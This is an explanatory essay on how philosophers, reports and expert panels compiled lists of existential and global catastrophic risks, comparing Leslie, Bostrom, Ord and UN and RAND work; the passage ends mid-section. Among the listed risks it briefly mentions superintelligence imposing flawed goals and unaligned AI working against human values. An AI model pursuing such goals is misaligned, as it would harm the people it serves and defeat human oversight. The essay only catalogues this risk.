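# How Lists of Existential Risks Were Compiled, and Why the Serious Ones Are Thought to Be Few

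## What a list of existential risks contains

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since the 1990s, philosophers and scientists have compiled lists of events that might cause either. Nearly all of these lists include nuclear war, and most also include pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and artificial intelligence.

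The United States put such a list into law in 2022. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act gives as examples nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, and accidental or deliberate harm from new technologies. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, remark that the criteria for choosing these hazards remain unclear. Other lists have the same problem. Readers cannot judge whether a list is complete or padded without knowing what qualifies a risk for inclusion, and compilers have not all meant the same thing by an entry.

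### Existential and global catastrophic risks

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the term by sorting risks according to their scope and intensity. A risk can threaten one person, a local group or everybody. It is endurable if the victims can recover, and terminal if they die or suffer permanent, crippling damage. Terminal risks include a life sentence for one person and genocide for one people. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

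This definition excludes many terrible events. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as endurable risks because humanity could eventually recover from either.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020), also a philosopher at Oxford, shortened the definition to risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". These include extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. A temporary dark age would not count. Ord did not intend the word "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals or of whatever beings might succeed *Homo sapiens*, a point that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* discusses.

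Philosophers still dispute the details of the definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers several definitions and rejects the simplest, the extinction of the human species. She points out that our species will end some day whatever anyone does, and that its gradual evolution into another one need not be a loss. She also notes that if an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, people living through one could never be certain that it had happened. The subjects of a worldwide totalitarian regime would not know whether it was permanent or would fall in the next generation. They could still have called the regime an existential risk beforehand, since a risk is only a chance of permanent loss.

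A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume of essays by specialists, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) meant anything that could cause death and destruction on a global scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports that Bostrom and Cirkovic would count a disaster that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, sets its threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population. With about eight billion people alive, the second death toll is about 80 times the first. Covid-19 falls between them. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, an update to his book, puts its death toll at more than 25 million and says it was not an existential risk.

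Whether a nuclear war counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether humanity recovers, and the death toll matters only so far as it makes recovery harder. Suppose that India and Pakistan fired their arsenals at each other. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, that over two billion people could die, with crop failure and famine reaching far beyond the two countries. That is about a quarter of humanity, well above either threshold. But if the billions of survivors and their descendants rebuilt, even over several centuries, humanity's long-term prospects would survive the war. Bostrom used an exchange between these two countries as his example of a nuclear war that is not an existential risk. Suppose instead that a larger war left the survivors living at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returned. Greaves gives that as a case of existential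 catastrophe without extinction.

Sundaram and Mani treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks. This classification mostly fits, but Bostrom's 2002 list includes the possibility that the technology needed for humanity's further development proves too difficult and progress stops. That could happen without killing anyone, so a threshold based on deaths would exclude it.

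### Categories, mechanisms, scenarios and risk factors

Compilers often set unlike things side by side, and nuclear war is a convenient case for pulling them apart.

A risk category is a broad class of causes that gets one entry on a list, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. A mechanism is the way a cause would do its damage. Blast and radiation would kill many people in a nuclear war, but the mechanism that could carry the harm around the world is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities dims the sun for years and harvests fail. Researchers can agree about a category and still disagree about its mechanism. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts the estimate of two billion deaths with 2019 work by Reisner and colleagues, which predicted that less soot would form and spread, and that the consequences would be milder.

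Different catastrophes can also cause harm through the same mechanism. A large asteroid impact or a very large volcanic eruption could darken the sky too and cause a similar famine. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues proposed a classification that uses such overlaps. They asked which critical system a catastrophe would damage, how the harm would spread across the globe, and how prevention and mitigation would fail, whereas earlier work had identified scenarios one at a time.

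A scenario is a particular sequence of events involving particular actors. Ord opens his book with one that nearly happened. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships were dropping depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, out of radio contact and unsure whether war had begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and refused. If the torpedo had struck the fleet, Ord argues, nuclear retaliation and then full-scale war would most likely have followed.

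That is one of many paths to nuclear war, so it cannot be more probable than nuclear war as a whole, though it can easily feel more probable. Bostrom warned of "good-story bias": if films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good plots and underestimate the likelihood of a sudden, dull extinction.

Finally, a risk factor is a condition that raises other risks. The EA Forum wiki entry *Existential risk factor* defines it as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and calls anything that lowers that probability a "security factor". A standard example of a risk factor is tension between great powers. It can make governments less willing to cooperate against pandemics and quicker to build dangerous weapons, so it may increase several of the listed risks at once.

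Ord's account of how nuclear risk changed after his book came out is almost entirely about conditions of this sort. He concludes that the risk had gone up, citing three developments that would not be entries on a list of existential risks: Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States, and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction.

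Some dangers belong under two of these headings. Nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly, in ÓhÉigeartaigh's judgement, but it would badly weaken the world's response to other threats. A civilisation damaged by it might be unable to divert an asteroid, so nuclear war is both a category of its own and a risk factor for asteroid impacts. Climate change has a similar double role. Anyone adding up probabilities has to decide which cause to list the deaths under when two causes combine, without counting them twice.

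The number of risks on a list also depends on how finely the compiler divides them. Bostrom's 2002 list has separate entries for the deliberate and the accidental misuse of nanotechnology, and several catch-all entries for unforeseen risks. Another compiler could merge the two nanotechnology entries and get a shorter list covering the same risks. How risks are divided also affects which ones count as new. The scientists who worked out nuclear winter in the 1980s described a new mechanism within a category of risk that people had feared for decades, so they found a new existential risk only if mechanisms are counted separately.

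### What the size of a risk means

Every existential risk has, by definition, the widest scope and the greatest intensity, so its size is measured by the estimated probability that it will cause an existential catastrophe within a stated period, usually a century. A war that would probably kill a third of humanity can therefore be a small existential risk if recovery afterwards is nearly certain.

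This probability expresses how strongly someone expects a catastrophe, given the evidence they have. It is not an observed frequency, such as the rate of house fires, because no existential catastrophe has happened. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, which accompanies an interview with a historian of the subject, reprints Ord's estimates, including a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that nuclear war leads to existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Hear This Idea traces this use of probability to Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century minister whose rule allowed people to reason in numbers about events without first watching them repeat.

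Bostrom calls this the "best current subjective estimate". He considered illustrating it with betting odds, but saw that anyone who bet on extinction and won could not collect the winnings.

Parts of an estimate can still rest on firm data. It helps to break the size of a risk into two factors:

size = P(event) × P(existential catastrophe, if the event happens)

For asteroids, astronomers can estimate the first factor. They have identified the paths of about 95 per cent of those more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a chance of 1 in 120,000 that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century. Nobody has observations from which to estimate the second factor, the chance that such an impact would end humanity's prospects. If it were one in ten, a figure invented for this example, the risk would be 1 in 1.2 million. Some scholars believe that human populations would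 survive even the impact of an object ten kilometres wide, like the one linked to the end of the dinosaurs. Both factors are matters of judgement for a weapon that nobody has yet built.

Humanity's survival so far limits how high the natural risks can be. In a 2019 calculation reported by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long record of the genus *Homo* to estimate the chance of extinction from natural causes at below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, objects that the calculation leaves out how natural threats would interact with weaknesses of modern civilisation that early humans did not share. Bostrom had argued years earlier that a clean record may prove less than it seems to, because people can only find themselves on a planet where no such disaster has yet wiped out their ancestors. The record also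 provides almost no evidence about technologies less than a century old.

The size of a risk depends on what people know, so learning more can change it even if the world stays the same. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the people involved had some reason at the time to give the outcome a probability above zero.

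Ord draws the same distinction for climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The evidence made extreme warming look less likely, although the climate itself had not changed. Cuts in emissions, by contrast, lower the estimate by reducing the danger itself.

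This limits how much readers can rely on the numbers, but does not make them worthless. Ord offers his own estimates as a guide to the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is reasonable to say the numbers involve some guesswork.

### Two claims about how the lists grew

If people had kept finding large new dangers over thirty years of compiling lists, it would be reasonable to expect more. Two claims, both disputed, give reasons not to expect more.

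One claim is that other scientists or writers had already identified most of the entries as grave dangers before existential risk researchers listed them. Sundaram and Mani's history gives this some support. They describe "concerned scientists", among them Einstein, Szilard and Oppenheimer, who feared the uses of nuclear physics long before anyone called existential risk a field, and others who went on to warn of environmental catastrophe, biological weapons and nanotechnology. But Bostrom wrote in 2002 that while some of the threats were relatively well known, others, including some of the gravest, had gone "almost unrecognized". The disagreement is partly about what counts as recognizing a risk, since a biologist may know that a virus could kill millions without ever having asked whether it could kill everyone.

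The other claim is that entries added later tend to be much smaller risks than the first few. Its supporters reason that large dangers are easier to notice, so early searchers will have found most of them. Ord holds that emerging risks, such as those from biotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence, may be much greater in the coming century than nuclear war or climate change, which first made people aware that they could destroy themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that the greatest direct risk of human extinction will come from technologies that do not yet exist.

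Some risks were added to lists later because people were slow to notice them, and others because they did not exist earlier. Asteroids threatened the Earth long before anybody put them on a list, but nobody in 1900 could have engineered a virus.

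## How individual authors compiled the early lists

Single authors or pairs of editors compiled the best-known lists of existential risks between 1996 and 2020. They read widely, decided for themselves what belonged, and gave reasons of uneven quality for leaving risks out. They also read one another, so one author's choices could easily pass into the next list.

Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer and biochemist, surveyed the subject in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). In their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) call it the first non-fiction book about possible existential catastrophes. The philosophers' lists began in 1996 with John Leslie of the University of Guelph in Canada.

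### Leslie's survey of dangers

Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) opens with two chapters on the dangers facing humanity, "War, Pollution, Disease" and "Other Dangers". Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, listed the book's 23 dangers in his review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). Leslie sorted them first by whether people already took them seriously.

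He considered seven to be well recognised: nuclear war, biological warfare, chemical warfare, destruction of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, poisoning by pollution, and disease. He thought the other sixteen often went unrecognised. Some were natural, such as volcanic eruptions, asteroid and comet impacts, a nearby supernova, and an extreme ice age brought on by an interstellar cloud. Others were man-made, such as genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers, physics experiments, and an unwillingness to rear children. Oddly, he also classed annihilation by extraterrestrials as man-made.

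Leslie added a group of risks from philosophy and religion. In *The end is nigh*, an article published a month before the book, Leslie (1996) explained why he included philosophers. Many of them taught that merely possible people have no right to be born, which suggests that nobody would be wronged if future generations never existed. He wrote that such doctrines would threaten human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

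An item could be listed if it was a conceivable route to human extinction, even an improbable one. One of Leslie's examples was a lump of quark matter, made in a particle accelerator, that converts everything it touches into more of itself until it has consumed the Earth. He granted that physicists expected quark matter to repel ordinary matter, but nobody could yet be sure. Cosmic rays had been colliding for billions of years without causing such a disaster, but this did not fully reassure him, because those collisions might have made only tiny lumps, high in the atmosphere, that decayed before they could grow.

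His subject was extinction, so he had no entry for a permanent dictatorship or an end to progress. He did not rank the entries by probability. Nanotechnology comes before computers in the numbered list, although in the article he called computers the main threat in the near future and thought runaway nanotechnology was probably two or three centuries away.

Leslie estimated the overall risk of extinction within five centuries. His survey of the dangers suggested about 5 per cent, which he then raised to 40 per cent for a reason discussed below. The book put the chance of survival slightly higher, at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell nevertheless complained that Leslie had assessed the risks one by one and declined to combine them into a single estimate, as an actuary would.

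Two of the 23 lines are catch-all entries, one natural and one man-made, and both read "something-we-know-not-what". Leslie's book describes the unknown man-made danger as "a nasty surprise like the Antarctic ozone hole" that, like the hole, would result from technological advances. The comparison is apt because industry had used the chemicals that caused the hole for decades before anyone discovered it. Matthew van der Merwe quoted the passage in the comments on an online essay, *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020).

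### Bostrom's grid and his four classes

In a footnote to his 2002 paper, Bostrom referred readers to the first two chapters of Leslie's survey for more detail on some of the risks he listed, and he thanked Leslie for comments. He also cited a *Discover* magazine article, "20 Ways the World Could End", and the debate that followed a *Wired* essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted to limit research into the most dangerous new technologies. To illustrate the risk from engineered diseases, Bostrom used a case from the news in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated animals.

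Bostrom's main addition was to sort risks by scope and intensity as a test for what belonged on the list. The journal version of his paper presents this test as a grid, with examples in five of the six cells.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |

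The treatment of the ozone layer shows how much the lists depended on their compilers' judgement. Leslie listed its destruction as a possible cause of extinction, since the world's plants and animals could not be shielded from the extra ultraviolet light. Bostrom used its thinning as his example of a global harm that people could endure. Only Leslie's list has an entry for ozone, but the two may not have disagreed about the science, since thinning is milder than destruction.

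Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes by outcome, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the definitions use the word "posthumanity", by which he meant a society of people whose abilities and lifespans technology has greatly increased.

- A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that causes extinction.
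- In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

| Class | Entries, in Bostrom's order |
|---|---|
| Bangs | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear holocaust; shutdown of a simulation in which we live; badly programmed superintelligence; genetically engineered biological agent; accidental misuse of nanotechnology; something unforeseen; physics disasters; naturally occurring disease; asteroid or comet impact; runaway global warming |
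| Crunches | Resource depletion or ecological destruction; a misguided world government or other static society; "dysgenic" pressures; technological arrest; something unforeseen |
| Shrieks | Takeover by an uploaded mind; flawed superintelligence; repressive totalitarian global regime; something unforeseen |
| Whimpers | Evolution erodes our potential or core values; an extraterrestrial civilisation kills us; something unforeseen |

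Bostrom's list also has 23 entries, but some causes appear more than once. Superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, is listed as both a bang (it could kill everyone) and a shriek (it could impose faulty goals on a posthuman world). An oppressive world government is listed as both a crunch and a shriek, and nanotechnology appears twice among the bangs. Each class also has its own catch-all entry. Without the repeats and catch-alls, 16 named causes remain.

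The bangs resemble Leslie's dangers, but most of the rest need some explanation. An uploaded mind is a human mind copied from a brain into a computer, where it might improve itself until it was powerful enough to stop anyone else from following. In the evolutionary whimper, posthuman beings who spent resources on anything unproductive, such as play, would lose ground to competitors who did not, until perhaps nothing we value was left.

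Beard and Torres attribute this widening of the subject partly to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. This influence is clearest in "technological arrest", where the posthuman world proves too hard to reach. Someone who thinks a long future of ordinary human life would be good enough has no reason to call that a catastrophe. Bostrom saw that the shrieks also depended on what people consider desirable, a problem he left unsolved. If a desirable future must include the people alive today, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would count as an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then.

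Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered the order as a starting point for discussion. He later described the order within the other classes in the same way. He compared the classes with each other more loosely. He thought a crunch was much less probable than a bang, and gave the shrieks "substantial probability". He took evolutionary decline seriously, but thought hostile aliens could be left to future generations. He gave no probabilities for individual entries, so readers can tell that he thought nuclear war was a more likely cause of extinction than an engineered virus, but not how much more likely. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

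Bostrom's catch-all for bangs comes seventh out of eleven. Taken at face value, this ranking means he thought a danger nobody had imagined was more likely to kill everyone than a physics disaster, a natural disease, an asteroid or runaway warming. He said the category was needed and warned against assuming that people had already thought of every serious danger, since new science or technology might reveal others. In the other three classes, the catch-all comes last.

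Bostrom also listed hazards he had rejected as too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster, including solar flares, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, supervolcanoes, loss of biodiversity, air pollution and a gradual loss of fertility. But he gave no argument for most of these exclusions, including supervolcanoes, and he did not apply the standard evenly. He kept physics disasters on the list, although the specific ones he described seemed impossible under the best current theories, because physicists keep discovering strange phenomena and other dangers might exist. He also included "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that intelligence would decline if intellectually gifted people had fewer children, while noting that IQ scores had been rising for a century and that natural evolution was probably too slow to matter.

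### Why nanotechnology came first

Bostrom presented an earlier version of the paper in April 2001 at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on the institute's website, he called the paper a "beefed-up version" of his talk, wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute, and said it gave particular attention to the destructive uses of nanotechnology.

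That attention shows in Bostrom's list, where nanotechnology appears first and sixth among the bangs. About a dozen of the paper's hundred or so references deal with it, and five of those came from the institute or its conferences. When Bostrom discussed whether a country might be justified in striking another to prevent an existential catastrophe, his example was a laboratory close to building self-replicating machines.

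The audience may help to explain why nanotechnology came first on Bostrom's list, but not why it was included, since Leslie had listed it five years before the talk. Bostrom did have arguments for putting it first. He thought that a destructive replicator would be easier to build than a defence against it, and that governments would struggle to control a technology that needed neither rare isotopes nor large factories. But these arguments drew heavily on people who already expected the technology to work as promised. Bostrom was a transhumanist with an interest in nanotechnology, and that interest may also have been what brought him to the Foresight gathering.

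### Whether the doomsday argument came before the lists

In the discussion of Dickens's essay, van der Merwe offered another account of where the lists came from. He suggested that writing on what he called the doomsday argument seems to have inspired first Leslie and then Bostrom to consider specific risks seriously. On this account, they began with a general reason to expect humanity to end early, then looked for possible causes.

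The cosmologist Brandon Carter devised the doomsday argument in the 1980s to estimate humanity's prospects from the number of people who have lived so far. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* explains it with a hundred numbered cubicles. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, each cubicle gets one person, and if it lands tails, only the first ten do. You wake up in a cubicle, open the door and see the number 7. The chance of your being in cubicle 7 is 1 in 10 if there are ten people, but only 1 in 100 if there are a hundred. The probability of tails therefore rises from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

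The next step is to treat your place in the order of human births like the number on the cubicle. About 60 billion people were born before you. Suppose that humanity will either die out within a century, after 200 billion births in all, or colonise the galaxy and reach 200 trillion. Suppose also that, before thinking about birth order, you gave early extinction a probability of 5 per cent. Your birth rank is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so the new probability is:

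(0.05 × 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.98

Many philosophers reject the argument, though they disagree about where it goes wrong. According to the *Primer*, the 5 per cent figure has to come from ordinary estimates of threats such as nuclear war, asteroid impacts and runaway nanotechnology. The doomsday argument can make an existing estimate more pessimistic, but it cannot identify any particular danger, so the entries on any list must have come from somewhere else.

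Leslie reasoned in this order. In the article he first discussed the dangers, which had led him to an estimate of 5 per cent, and then used Carter's argument to raise it to 40. The book covers the dangers in chapters 1 and 2 and the doomsday argument in chapters 5 and 6. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) again treated the argument as a reason to re-estimate threats, even in a weakened form that allows for a future not yet settled.

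Van der Merwe has a better case, however, about the order in which Leslie became interested in these topics, which can differ from the order of his reasoning. Lifeboat Foundation's biographical note, *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C*, says that he was a philosopher of cosmology who came to the subject by asking why observers find themselves where they do, and that he wrote many articles defending the doomsday argument. Bostrom cites one from 1989, seven years before the book. The reviewer in London Review of Books' *The End of the World* saw the argument as the source of Leslie's whole message. The argument probably explains why a philosopher of cosmology wrote two chapters about war, pollution and disease.

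The evidence that the doomsday argument led Bostrom to compile his list is weaker. He published papers on the argument in 1999 and 2000, shortly before his list, so the dates fit. But the 2002 paper begins with the dangers of accelerating technology and discusses the doomsday argument only after the list is complete. By then Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to apply the argument to humanity's actual situation. Beard and Torres give a more convincing explanation. They suggest that transhumanists spent the 1990s thinking about what new technologies could achieve, and gradually noticed how destructive those technologies could be.

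### From Rees to Ord

The cosmologist Martin Rees brought the subject to a much larger audience with *Our Final Century* in 2003. According to Beard and Torres, he explored threats that other scientists had already identified, including artificial intelligence, biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. He asked whether civilisation would survive the century, so the dangers he considered included a collapse that left survivors. He gave a single overall estimate, an even chance that civilisation would survive, and did not rank the dangers. Beard and Torres think the estimate has little scientific value but credit it with attracting attention.

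Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe* in 2004. He examined four cases in detail: asteroid impacts, accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism. He wanted to know how much a society should spend to prevent disasters that are very unlikely and very costly, and he did not need a complete list because he chose cases to show how cost-benefit analysis could deal with such disasters.

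Bostrom and Cirkovic had specialists write the entries for their 2008 volume. Its hazard chapters are grouped into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence come under unintended consequences, while nuclear war, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism come under hostile acts. The editors did not require a catastrophe to be permanent, as Bostrom had in 2002. They included chapters on supervolcanoes and exploding stars, which he had rejected then, but none on his stranger entries, such as the simulation shutdown.

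Beard and Torres find the same weakness in this arrangement, Leslie's book and Bostrom's paper. Sorting risks by their main cause encourages researchers to trace a path from each trigger to a disaster and look for a way to block it. That works if a disaster has only a few simple causes, but less well if several moderate problems act together, because no single chapter or entry covers the combination.

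Ord returned to the stricter standard in 2020 and combined it with a broad survey. His main list, which Dickens reproduces, has three natural risks (asteroids and comets, supervolcanic eruptions, stellar explosions), three existing human-caused ones (nuclear weapons, climate change, environmental damage) and three future ones (pandemics, unaligned artificial intelligence, dystopian scenarios). An unaligned system pursues goals at odds with human values. Ord grouped the risks by origin but also gave most of them a probability, so readers can rank those by probability, which they could not do with Leslie's list or Bostrom's.

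Ord included even very improbable natural hazards, such as stellar explosions, which he put at about one in a billion for the coming century. His estimates also cast doubt on Bostrom's decision to exclude supervolcanoes while listing asteroids, since Ord thought a supervolcano a hundred times more likely than an asteroid or comet to cause an existential catastrophe. His table has a line for "other" anthropogenic risks and a catch-all for "unforeseen" ones, but unlike Leslie, he has no separate catch-all for natural disasters. Humanity's long survival limits the total natural risk, including the risk from hazards nobody has thought of.

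### What the lists have in common

Leslie, Bostrom, the 2008 editors and Ord all gave their entries separate headings, which makes it possible to compare them line by line.

| Category | Leslie 1996 | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008 | Ord 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered pathogens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural disease | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
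| Climate change | Yes | Runaway warming only | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroids and comets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computers or AI | Yes | Yes, twice | Yes | Yes |
| Other environmental damage | Yes | Yes | No separate chapter | Yes |
| Volcanic eruptions | Yes | Rejected | Yes | Yes |
| Stellar explosions | Yes | Rejected | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | Yes, twice | Yes | No separate line |
| Physics experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate line |
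| Permanent dictatorship or dystopia | No | Yes, twice | Yes | Yes |
| Catch-all | Two | Four | None | One |

Six categories appear on all four lists: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, natural disease, climate change, asteroids and comets, and computers or artificial intelligence. This agreement is less impressive because the compilers did not work independently. Bostrom used Leslie's book, then co-edited the 2008 volume, and Ord was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford.

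Some headings also changed meaning. Leslie's entry for computers covered the failure of machines that control nuclear weapons or vital information systems, and the possibility that intelligent machines would replace people. Ord's covers only artificial intelligence with the wrong goals. Nanotechnology, which Bostrom had ranked first, no longer had its own entry by 2020.

Leslie's 1996 list included all six constant categories. Bostrom added six causes that have no clear counterpart there: simulation shutdown, an oppressive or static world government, dysgenic pressures, technological arrest, an uploaded mind and evolutionary decline. Of these, only the oppressive government clearly reappears among Ord's main headings, as a dystopian scenario.

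## How reports and expert panels cut long lists down

Leslie, Bostrom and Ord each decided for themselves which risks to list. Several later compilers have tried to rely less on one person's judgement, gathering many candidates and choosing among them by a stated rule, such as a survey, a vote or a count of earlier mentions. This lets readers see how an entry got onto the list, but the rule may not pick out the risks most likely to end humanity.

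### Collecting candidates and screening them

Tähtinen, Toivonen and Rashidfarokhi (2024) compiled the longest of these lists in *Landscape and domains of possible future threats*, using 1,714 literature sources and consulting 54 experts to identify 153 possible future crises. They deliberately avoided choosing the most important threats. They thought earlier work had concentrated on a few threats known from history and relied too much on subjective priorities.

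Tähtinen and colleagues sorted the crises with PESTLE, a planning checklist named after the initials of its six categories. *What could go wrong?*, a post in an online literature review on societal collapse, gives the totals: 34 political crises, 23 economic, 25 social, cultural or health-related, 31 technological, 8 legal and 32 environmental. The list includes pandemics and uncontrolled AI, but also hyperinflation, an ageing population and lack of access to broadband, because it covered crises that could go badly for a single society as well as those that threaten the whole world.

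In *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction also began with a broad catalogue, but asked which of its entries could lead to a global catastrophe. The catalogue contains 302 hazards that the office and the International Science Council had already described. They fall into eight types, from 88 biological hazards to only eight societal ones.

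Specialists in each type judged whether a hazard had "escalation potential", meaning that in a vulnerable society it could set off a chain of damage ending in a global or existential catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues used 254 responses. They dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses, and kept the ten with the highest level of agreement:

agreement = yes answers ÷ (yes answers + no answers)

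All 26 people who assessed international armed conflict thought it could escalate. Of the 77 who assessed flash floods, 38 (49 per cent) thought these could escalate.

The ten hazards were:

- gases and fine particles from volcanoes
- deadly pandemics
- microbes that have become resistant to drugs
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radioactive substances
- breakdowns in infrastructure such as power and communications
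- weaknesses in the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to the internet)
- armed conflict between countries
- environmental damage caused by war

This rule rewards consensus, regardless of severity. A hazard that all five of its assessors thought could escalate would rank above one that 95 out of 100 thought could escalate, even if the second was far deadlier. That may be why algal blooms made the list and asteroids did not, although the catalogue has nine hazards from space. Toxic blooms can kill fish and poison people who eat shellfish, but the worst outcome Stauffer and colleagues describe for them is a major environmental crisis. That is far short of the death of a tenth of humanity, which is one of their tests for a global catastrophe.

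Respondents also noticed that the catalogue lacked climate change and artificial intelligence. Screening could only select from what the catalogue contained, so Stauffer and colleagues added both separately, as processes that can make many other hazards worse. Without this addition, their method would have missed AI, which Ord considers the greatest existential risk of this century.

A horizon scan looks for issues that have had too little attention, starting from a panel's own suggestions instead of an existing catalogue. Dal Prá and colleagues published one on global catastrophic risk in 2024. According to *What could go wrong?*, written by a member of the panel, the 32 scientists submitted 96 issues they thought people were overlooking, then cut them to the 15 that a majority considered most important.

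The 15 include AI in nuclear weapons systems, governments too weak or indebted to respond to disasters, cascading failures in the food supply, and satellite collisions that fill low orbit with debris. Another is termination shock. If people cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere and then had to stop suddenly, temperatures could quickly rise by several degrees.

Many of these are ways a familiar disaster could begin, or conditions that would make several disasters worse. Putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, for example, could make an accidental launch more likely. Two of the 15 overlap heavily, since both concern people losing the ability to tell truth from falsehood. The panel was looking for neglected issues, so leaving asteroids off its list does not mean its members thought asteroids were harmless.

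### Lists taken from earlier lists

Another method is to count how often previous writers have named each risk. Sepasspour (2023), in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that governments should plan for global catastrophes as a group, because different disasters often call for similar responses. According to *What could go wrong?*, he reviewed 31 books and 7 reports and found that eight risks came up most often: artificial intelligence, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions.

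The post says these are probably the "main" global catastrophic risks. That seems fair as a description of what the field worries about, but a count of mentions measures attention rather than the size of the risk. A large danger discovered last year would score badly, while a minor one would score well if thirty authors had taken it from the same book.

The US government chose the risks before the research began. The 2022 Act required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked RAND, an American research organisation, to help. Their request named six subjects: nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes, climate change, asteroid or comet impacts, and AI. The first five match examples in the Act. AI replaces the Act's much broader reference to new technologies, although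 engineered pathogens are covered under pandemics.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) therefore concentrated on assessing the six in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, and found that the evidence varied widely. Geologists can use the record of past asteroid impacts and eruptions to estimate how often they occur. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. For AI there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling, so Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

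They recommended that governments keep looking for other risks that "might be lurking in the shadows of society's collective ignorance". Their own six entries are weak evidence of how many others a search would find, because the request had set the focus in advance.

### Looking for gaps with a grid

Surveys, votes and counts can only select from risks that somebody has already thought of. Stauffer and colleagues tried to address this by looking for features their ten hazards shared, such as rapid growth, global reach and the ability to overwhelm normal emergency services. Governments could then prepare for hazards with those features without a complete list.

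Avin and colleagues had suggested a more systematic search in 2018. Their classification describes a catastrophe by three things:

- **The critical system it damages.** A system is critical if disturbing it too far could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The seven groups range from physical conditions, cells and organs up to ecosystems and technological systems such as food supply and health care.
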